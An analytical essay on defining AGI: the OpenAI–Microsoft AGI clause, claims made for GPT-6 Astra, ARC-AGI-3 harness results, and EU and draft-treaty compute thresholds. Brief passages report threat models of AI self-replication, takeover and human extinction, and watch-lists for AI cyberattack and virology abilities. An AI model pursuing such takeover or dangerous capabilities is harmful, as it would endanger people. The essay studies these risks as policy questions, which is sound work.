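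Counting settings is more definite than talking about flexibility, and Kriuk is right that human work on AI systems often goes unmentioned. But adaptive intelligence works poorly as a class for intermediate systems because it has no members. Kriuk himself says that no system without hyperparameters exists. The systems that people find hard to classify, especially LLMs, all stay in the narrow class with Deep Blue.

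The stages may also come in a different order. If engineers made hundreds of choices while training a model that then did most human jobs, the model would be an AGI by OpenAI's definition without ever having been adaptive by Kriuk's. Kriuk also counts the choice of a prompt as a kind of setting, but by that standard the briefing a new employee needs is a setting too.

### Milestones instead of one word

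Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, tries to avoid the term "AGI". At the start of 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she disagreed with a claim that the LLM Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, pointing out that it couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. But she thought the dispute wasn't very interesting, because people interpret phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" so differently.

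Cotra proposes to forecast a "self-sufficient AI population" instead, meaning AI systems that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and operate the robots that do all this. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Many people who say that AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd, which she considers an advantage of the milestone because it reveals a real disagreement.

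Cotra's milestone breaks another principle in "Levels of AGI", that a system should be judged by what it could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. An AI that could run a power station doesn't make the AI population self-sufficient while people still run the power stations. Cotra accepts this because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can.

The milestone suits her purpose of judging whether AI could take over the world, but it doesn't help classify today's systems, because they all fall on the same side of it. Nearer milestones can be more useful for this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, called the term "AGI" not very useful and recommended watching for three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research without human help. A system could have one of these and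 still be unable to fold clothes or drive a car. Hendrycks published his definition of AGI seven months later, so he evidently came to think a precise version of the term was also worth having.

### From a grade to a forecast

"Levels of AGI" gives Deep Blue and AlphaGo the same grade, although only AlphaGo learned in a way closely related to how today's reasoning models learn. The grade is correct for both systems, but it isn't evidence about which method could be developed further.

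The same caution applies to a rising score. The score of OpenAI's leading model rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029. But all 30 points came from seven of the ten abilities, while memory storage stayed at 0, retrieval at 4 and speed at 3. If later models improved only in those seven, the score would climb steadily and then stop at 77.

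Two models are too few to establish a trend, and developers are working on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that improving it might require an added module that keeps updating the network's weights from experience. If that works, the total score will rise by up to 10 points, whether the module is a small extension of current LLM design or a replacement for it.

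## OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and the claim made for GPT-6 Astra

A contract that gives one company rights to everything short of AGI requires a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is AGI, whereas researchers can publish ten separate scores and let readers decide. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract for several years. It classified systems by declaration, so a system would become AGI when someone with the authority to do so declared it AGI.

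### Licensing everything short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman explained in OpenAI (2019) that the organisation needed a lot of money for computing power, but that building a product to earn it would mean changing its focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

Brockman described an AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. He said the main advances since 2012, from image recognition to writing text, had all come from deep neural networks and growing computing power, and he expected the new computing platform to "scale to AGI". If he was right, the last pre-AGI system and the first AGI would come from much the same method, so the lawyers could not have used a list of technologies to separate them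 and had to make the licence depend on whether a system had reached AGI.

At first OpenAI could also withhold a system without calling it AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to. Microsoft's rights later became much broader, and the AGI boundary mattered more.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's website stated by November 2023 that the six directors of its nonprofit parent would determine when the company had "attained AGI", as defined in its charter, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Seeks To Remove Commercial ‘AGI’ Constraint* reports that this was meant to prevent the misuse of AGI for commercial gain by keeping it under the nonprofit's control. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something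 so specific, though he saw no legal obstacle.

Later that month the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. By the end of November the definition of AGI was unchanged, but five of the six directors who would have applied it had left the board.

### Pre-AGI until somebody says otherwise

Under this arrangement, every system counted as pre-AGI until the board decided otherwise, whatever its abilities. GPT-4 therefore had the same status as a much simpler system, such as a spam filter. Microsoft's researchers could write that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI without putting the company's licence at risk.

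Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, asked a court, rather than the board, to decide whether GPT-4 was an AGI. In a lawsuit filed in February 2024, he claimed that it already was, citing the "sparks" paper among other things, and that it therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit in June, before any judge had ruled on the question.

Musk's argument depends on a distinction that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In many games the scorer's ruling is final, but it can still be wrong, because there is a rule about what counts as a goal and the scorer can misapply it. If the only rule were the scorer's opinion, it would be a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". OpenAI's board was supposed to be an ordinary scorer, since the charter gave it a rule. But "most economically valuable work" is so vague that the board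 could have defended either answer for a wide range of systems, and for those systems the arrangement was close to scorer's discretion.

OpenAI had the power to declare AGI and also a stake in the outcome. A declaration would have taken valuable rights away from Microsoft, so OpenAI could gain from making one early. Fortune (2025) describes this power as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would use it prematurely. Microsoft had a reason to say that no system was good enough to count as AGI.

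### The $100 billion definition

The two companies seem to have dealt with the vagueness by adding a number. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between them. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement required an AGI to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the maximum returns owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a version in which the systems needed only the *ability* to generate those profits. This difference is important because a system could have that ability years before it earned the money, and someone would have to estimate the ability. Neither company has published the agreement's text.

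The number makes sense as protection for investors. OpenAI couldn't declare AGI to escape its obligations before it was able to meet them, and at the time it didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

The profit threshold is a poor way to classify systems, because profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do. Suppose OpenAI built a program that could do every office job, and a rival gave away an equally good one the next day. OpenAI's program might never earn $100 billion, though its abilities would be unchanged. Narrow AI, on the other hand, can contribute to profits of that size. Alphabet made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and the software that chooses advertisements is narrow. The requirement to outperform people at most work would exclude that software, so this requirement alone separates general systems from narrow ones, and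 it is as vague as it was in the charter.

### An expert panel, then fixed dates

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, according to the companies' joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure itself and could have lost as much as $10 billion without it, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

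A verified declaration would also have less effect than before. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired in 2030.

The panel would have guarded against OpenAI declaring AGI too early, but not too late, because it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration. The companies also didn't announce who would sit on the panel or what test it would use. Without a test, the experts would have had the same disagreements as everyone else about what counts as AGI, with billions of dollars depending on the answer.

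One clause in the same agreement avoided the problem by using thresholds of computing power, which anyone with access to the records can measure. The thresholds would apply to Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI had been reached.

In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and would run until 2032, and that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read those words as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI's *Our structure* also no longer includes the sentence about the board's decision.

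So no system ever left the pre-AGI class under the clause. OpenAI said the new terms offered greater predictability, which is surely true, since everyone can agree on whether a fixed date, 2032, has arrived.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an LLM designed to operate ordinary software and carry out long tasks by itself. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told reporters that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

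When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to another report of the briefing quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. A year earlier, a yes could have started the process of ending OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI, and its leaders disagreed on how to talk about AGI. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that AI could only simulate facets of human behaviour.

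Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less hesitant, posting on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and that Astra had trained on 100,000 of his company's chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). It was his second such announcement of the year. In the first, in March, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot.

Huang sells the chips, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so both men had commercial reasons for their claims. That doesn't make them wrong. The more serious problem is that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so there is nothing definite to check.

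We can still apply the definition in OpenAI's charter to Astra. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of multi-step office workflows, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. We can't tell from these scores whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work, because they don't include a comparison with people who do that work. OpenAI has its own benchmark for economically valuable tasks, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

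Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Someone will probably find them, but they would refute only the claim that Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities. The charter's standard covers only most economically valuable work, and few employers need the trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

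### Comparing Astra with earlier tests

A week after Astra's launch, Goertzel's AGI Society tried to provide a standard for judging claims of AGI. Its paper, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), compares the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the previous 76 years. It begins by stating that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

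The tests have very different requirements. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation. In the Lovelace Test, it has to create something that its designers can't explain. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures what share of ordinary human jobs a machine can do. In the coffee test, associated with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which a model without a robot body can't attempt. Whether Astra should have to pass the coffee test depends on whether AGI covers only cognitive tasks, as it does under most current definitions.

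The society found good evidence about Astra's reasoning, programming and use of computers. But nobody had tested Astra on some of the other abilities the proposed tests cover.

It also included ten tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Among the tasks are following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three require work at the level of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize, respectively. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

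Marcus referred to these tasks in his reply to Huang, whom he accused of offering "no evidence and no definitions" and of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester objected that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The number of tasks required supports this objection, because a system that did all seven of the other tasks would still need to produce at least one piece of work worthy of a major prize, which hardly any human can do.

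The bet is fairer if we read it as Marcus and Brundage described it. Passing would be strong evidence of generality, but they didn't say that a general system must pass. Similarly, a world record shows that an athlete is fit, but most fit people hold no records. So the ten tasks support Marcus's complaint that Huang hadn't shown Astra to be an AGI, but they can't establish that it isn't one.

### Two scores on one benchmark

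The most disputed evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, the newest of Chollet's benchmarks. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported two top scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

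The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. An LLM by itself only turns an input into an output. To play a game, it needs a program that sends it the current position, passes its move to the game and sends back the new position. That program also determines which parts of the model's earlier work to include in its input.

ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes but discards the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it gets too long.

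ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it should reason:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores come from different settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. This suggests that its main difficulty was retaining what it had worked out, rather than working it out. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

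Before releasing the benchmark, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many moves they needed. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to continue needing fewer moves than AI systems. The result counts in Astra's favour by Chollet's measure of efficient learning, but Astra started with far more knowledge than any of the 500.

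ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI had arrived, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the results.

### Does the harness belong to the system?

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9% score. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that this score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. That is a good reason not to use the higher score to rank Astra against other companies' models, but a weak reason to deny that Astra has the ability, since a car can do 200 kilometres an hour even if its gearbox is patented.

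ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models fairly under the same minimal conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. It uses the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with the memory features its makers built for it. The Provider Adapter score should matter more to business customers who will use those features with Astra.

But there must be a limit on what software counts as part of the system, or any model could pass any test. A programmer could write a harness that reads the board, searches for the winning moves and leaves the model only to approve them. The score would then reflect the programmer's intelligence, much as the replies of Block's machine reflected the intelligence of its programmers. A reasonable rule is to count software if it would work unchanged on tasks its programmers had never considered. This rule would include software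 that preserves a model's reasoning, which is useful for drafting a contract as well as for playing a game, but exclude a hand-written maze solver.

In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra run code it had written. For a maze full of guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a path, fight and predict the guards' patrols. People had supplied only the means to run programs, so the ability to solve the maze came from the model. ARC Prize still attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and warns against comparing them with the human results, because the people tested had no such tools.

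An expert panel would have had to settle all this before it could verify a claim that Astra is AGI. The claim could be about the network alone, the network with OpenAI's memory features, or the whole product with a browser and a programming language, and the answer might differ for each.

### Abilities borrowed from other models

Days after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra helped put it into a form that a computer can check. The proof therefore doesn't by itself show that Astra could solve such a problem, which weakens it as evidence that Astra was AGI.

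Borrowing evidence from other models is hard to avoid. The society's own table does it for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, where there were no results for Astra, and clearly marks the evidence as coming from earlier GPT models. Evidence from a predecessor is usually safe to use for an ability such as holding a conversation, which each new model has done at least as well as the last. It is less safe where further training could have damaged a skill, and evidence from a more capable successor is not safe to use at all.

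Pooling abilities is reasonable when the models work together. If Astra could pass a hard theorem to the internal model and use the answer, the pair would have both abilities, just as a collection of specialised services might amount to an AGI. The charter's use of the plural "systems" supports this. But the candidate for AGI would then be the combination, and customers who bought access to Astra did not get the internal model.

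### OpenAI's evidence since September

OpenAI has since published better evidence about one kind of valuable work, its own research. On 18 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra with a report on how much of that research its agents do unaided. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

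The agents handled 79% of training-run monitoring jobs by themselves, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models. Yet in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. An assistant that fails at half of its longer tasks can still be more useful than a colleague if it is fast and its failures are easy to spot. This makes the charter's word "outperform" harder to apply, because the agents were not yet reliable enough to replace the engineer, but most of the researchers would have chosen them anyway.

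Altman has continued to make large claims without using the term "AGI". Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* reported that in November he told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now, in most cases, smarter than the best scientists, and that he offered no specific evidence. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported that in early December he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Under the 2023 contract, Microsoft would have had to clarify with him whether he meant AGI.

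## Laws and a draft treaty that classify by training compute

OpenAI and Microsoft could wait until a system existed before anyone decided whether it was an AGI. A regulator who wants to prevent harm may not be able to wait, because somebody could misuse or copy a dangerous system as soon as it is finished. EU law and a proposed treaty therefore use a definition by route with legal consequences, classifying AI models partly by how much computation goes into training them, which companies plan before training starts.

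The European Union regulates "general-purpose AI models", and the draft treaty is about superintelligence, so neither text uses AGI as its main category. But people applying either text have to distinguish early on between models with broad abilities and large models that do one job.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication in the format computers use for fractions and very large numbers. For most large language models, engineers estimate training compute as

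C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training run. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token.

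Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for the smallest Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

A single H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would need about 46 years to do this at half its top speed, and a thousand would need 17 days.

The formula doesn't suit every kind of network, so companies can also multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

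Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of training data, so a smaller model can take more compute than a larger one. One language model in the guidelines has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, while another with 3.8 billion parameters took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, because the smaller model's developers used eleven times as much text.

### General-purpose models in EU law

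The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies that sell such models in the EU must document how they made them, publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy.

This is a definition by endpoint, and companies had no simple way to check whether a model met it. The Commission decided that it couldn't draw up a precise list of the tasks a general model must be able to do. It chose an indicative criterion with two parts instead:

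- the model's training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP;
- the model can generate language (as text or speech), or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The Commission based the figure of 10²³ on market practice, not on a finding that generality begins there. An introductory passage of the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should count as general, so the Commission looked at how much computation companies typically use to train models of about that size. An earlier draft had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that its examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and nonprofits, which the law wasn't meant for.

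The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the criterion is "not an absolute rule". A model below the threshold still counts if it is general enough, and one above it doesn't count if it is too specialised.

The guidelines give several examples of specialised models, each with an imagined training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models that play chess or video games, or that simulate the weather or other physical systems, don't meet the second part of the criterion because they don't generate language, images or video from text. Models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, set lyrics to music or make sound effects produce language of a sort, so they meet both parts, but the Commission would still exempt them if they can do only a narrow set of tasks well. It treats models that sharpen or repair images the same way, although they start from a picture rather than text and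 so don't obviously meet the second part.

Training compute alone doesn't identify a kind of technology, because a company could use the same number of operations to train a chess program and a chatbot. The Commission excludes the chess program because of its output, and the transcription model because of its narrow range of tasks. To exclude the transcription model, officials have to judge how general it is, a judgement the criterion was meant to spare them. They have to do this only in unusual cases, so the criterion still saves a lot of work.

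### Models presumed to pose systemic risk

The Act has a second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model trained with more compute than this matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks it poses to society, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training begins. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

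A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark scores or forecasts of them. Promising safeguards won't overturn it, because the European Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this class, but it has to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

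A compute threshold also needs a rule for which operations count towards the total. The guidelines include the computation used to generate private training data, including data the company later discards. They leave out experiments that help only because engineers learn something from them. Such experiments may contribute a great deal to a model, but it would be hard to say where counting them should stop.

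The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which engineers train a new model to imitate an existing one. Distillation can give a small model abilities that its own compute total doesn't reflect.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, is a much stricter proposal, a full draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could kill everyone, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, starting before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

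The table compares their thresholds with the EU's.

| Training compute (FLOP) | EU rules | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Usually not general-purpose | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Usually not general-purpose | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | General-purpose if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Needs approval and monitoring |
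| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | As above | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| Over 10²⁵ | If general-purpose, also presumed to pose systemic risk | Banned, with possible exceptions |

The EU would classify the model with 8 billion parameters as general-purpose, and the treaty would require approval for it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese LLM from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the treaty would ban a new training run of that size. The treaty would set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models, because inspectors could not recall the many copies people already have.

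To enforce the thresholds, governments would locate the world's AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small company could train modest models without supervision but could not practically train a banned one.

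If a developer breaks the draft treaty's training limits without authorisation, the parties "shall" assume that the developer aims to create superintelligence, even if the developer denies it. Some drug laws similarly treat possession of a large quantity as evidence of an intention to sell. The surveys of AGI projects, by contrast, had to rely largely on what builders said about their goals.

### The limits on research

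A cap on training compute would not stop progress if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- methods for spreading training across many sites, or for getting around the thresholds;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
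- better designs for AI chips.

An international technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. It would also keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those.

Under the treaty, people could still use existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when it took effect. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, new materials, climate models and robots for particular tasks. The technical body could also permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles. This would leave tool AI and the general models that people already had.

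The line between applications and general methods would be hard to draw. The transformer, for example, came out of work on translation, a specific application. It also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance in language modelling by a factor of 7.2, according to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that Scher and colleagues cite. An official in 2017 could reasonably have approved the project as translation research without foreseeing its wider use, and the technical body could do the same with the transformer's successor.

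### Why not test abilities instead?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do. They limit it by compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they want to stop dangerous models from being made.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives similar reasons. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable. Companies can estimate training compute in advance, and outsiders such as data centre owners may be able to check it without seeing the company's secrets. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold mostly affects organisations that can afford to comply.

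Aguirre's test is instead based on abilities, and requires high autonomy, generality and intelligence together. It classifies the Commission's examples easily, since a weather model isn't general however many operations its makers use. But an inspector could apply the test to a model that doesn't exist yet only by forecasting its abilities, and would still have to decide how much autonomy is "high".

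The test does account for software written around an LLM, which can make the model much more autonomous without changing its training compute. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre estimated a 5% chance that AI would reach human-level agency by scaling up current techniques, and a 90% chance that it would do so by combining them with other known ones. He also favours limits on computing power, so he doesn't treat the two approaches as rivals.

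### A large specialised model

ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, is a real example of the kind of model the Commission imagined. The company trained it to fill in hidden parts of proteins' sequences, shapes and functions, much as BERT learned to fill in missing words. It reported using about 10²⁴ FLOP for training, more than the 8-billion-parameter language model needed. ESM3 can propose new proteins, but it can't write a letter or learn a board game.

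It is not a general-purpose model under the EU guidelines, because it generates proteins rather than language or pictures. Its training compute is almost exactly at the level where the draft treaty's ban begins, so a company would need an exception to train a slightly larger version. AlphaFold 2 took less than 10²² FLOP to train and would have needed no permission. Neither program is close to general in the sense that matters for AGI, despite the very large difference in their training compute.

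ESM3 isn't a step towards AGI, but a regulator might have other reasons to watch it. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower limit of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, out of concern that they could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. An inspector can't tell from a single threshold for all models whether a model raises concerns about pathogens or about AGI.

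### How a fixed threshold erodes

A threshold also misses models that are small but capable, and better algorithms produce more of these every year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C₀ today will take

C₀ / rᵗ

after t years. Ho and colleagues estimated that r was about 3 for language models. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²³ in a year, 1.1 × 10²³ in two years and 1.2 × 10²² in four. A few months later it would drop below 10²², the level at which the draft treaty requires no approval.

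The true rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. If r is 60, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take less than 14 months. Progress may also come in jumps. At a factor of 3 a year, the gain from the transformer alone equaled nearly two years of ordinary improvement. Another invention like it could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning.

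Companies can also improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer. The extra computation that raised o3's score on Chollet's puzzles, for example, didn't count as training. Erben and colleagues write that the link between computation in the first stage of training and a model's abilities has weakened for reasons like this.

### Moving the thresholds

The usual reply is that thresholds can change. The Commission can adjust the EU's 10²⁵ figure and is supposed to keep it up to date. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

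Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU wants its upper class to contain the most advanced models. Companies have been spending more on training, and Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year, so the EU's threshold would have to rise to keep pace. Scher and colleagues want to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, so their threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. If both thresholds started at 10²⁵ operations, and each year the first was multiplied by 4 and the second divided by 3, after two years they would be 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁴, a 144-fold difference.

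Erben and colleagues recommend the first approach, using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That is workable, but the class would not track any particular ability. A model as capable as last year's leader would drop out of the class, even though many more people could afford to make one.

Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks to a third of its size each year, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. By the third year, inspectors would have to track single chips. Barnett thinks that regulation by compute would probably become infeasible at some point if this continued, for instance when one consumer graphics chip was enough to train a dangerous model.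 The treaty's drafters therefore want to restrict research, even though they consider such restrictions a bad idea in most fields. Their plan has the same problem as the translation project, since it depends on officials recognising which research would reduce the compute needed for general AI.

### Adding tests of ability

Regulators can also use training compute as a first filter and then test what the model can do. The EU rules already allow this when a provider contests a classification or the Commission designates a smaller model. The Commission may also later use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying abilities.

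This division of work makes sense because compute is known early and test results are more informative. But it would catch a small, capable model only if somebody thought to test it, and it works less well when the main danger is that the model exists. Barnett points out that a company may need 10,000 chips or more to train a leading model but only a few to run it, and that nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

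Whether to let people keep existing models also depends on how capable those models are. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running them would do little to help create superintelligence. That looks less certain now that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

Changing the compute thresholds would not help much against a method that needs little computation. The drafters foresaw that people might invent such a method to escape a ban on current methods, so they defined AI very broadly, as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. They concede that this definition may be too broad and should be refined to exclude spellcheckers.
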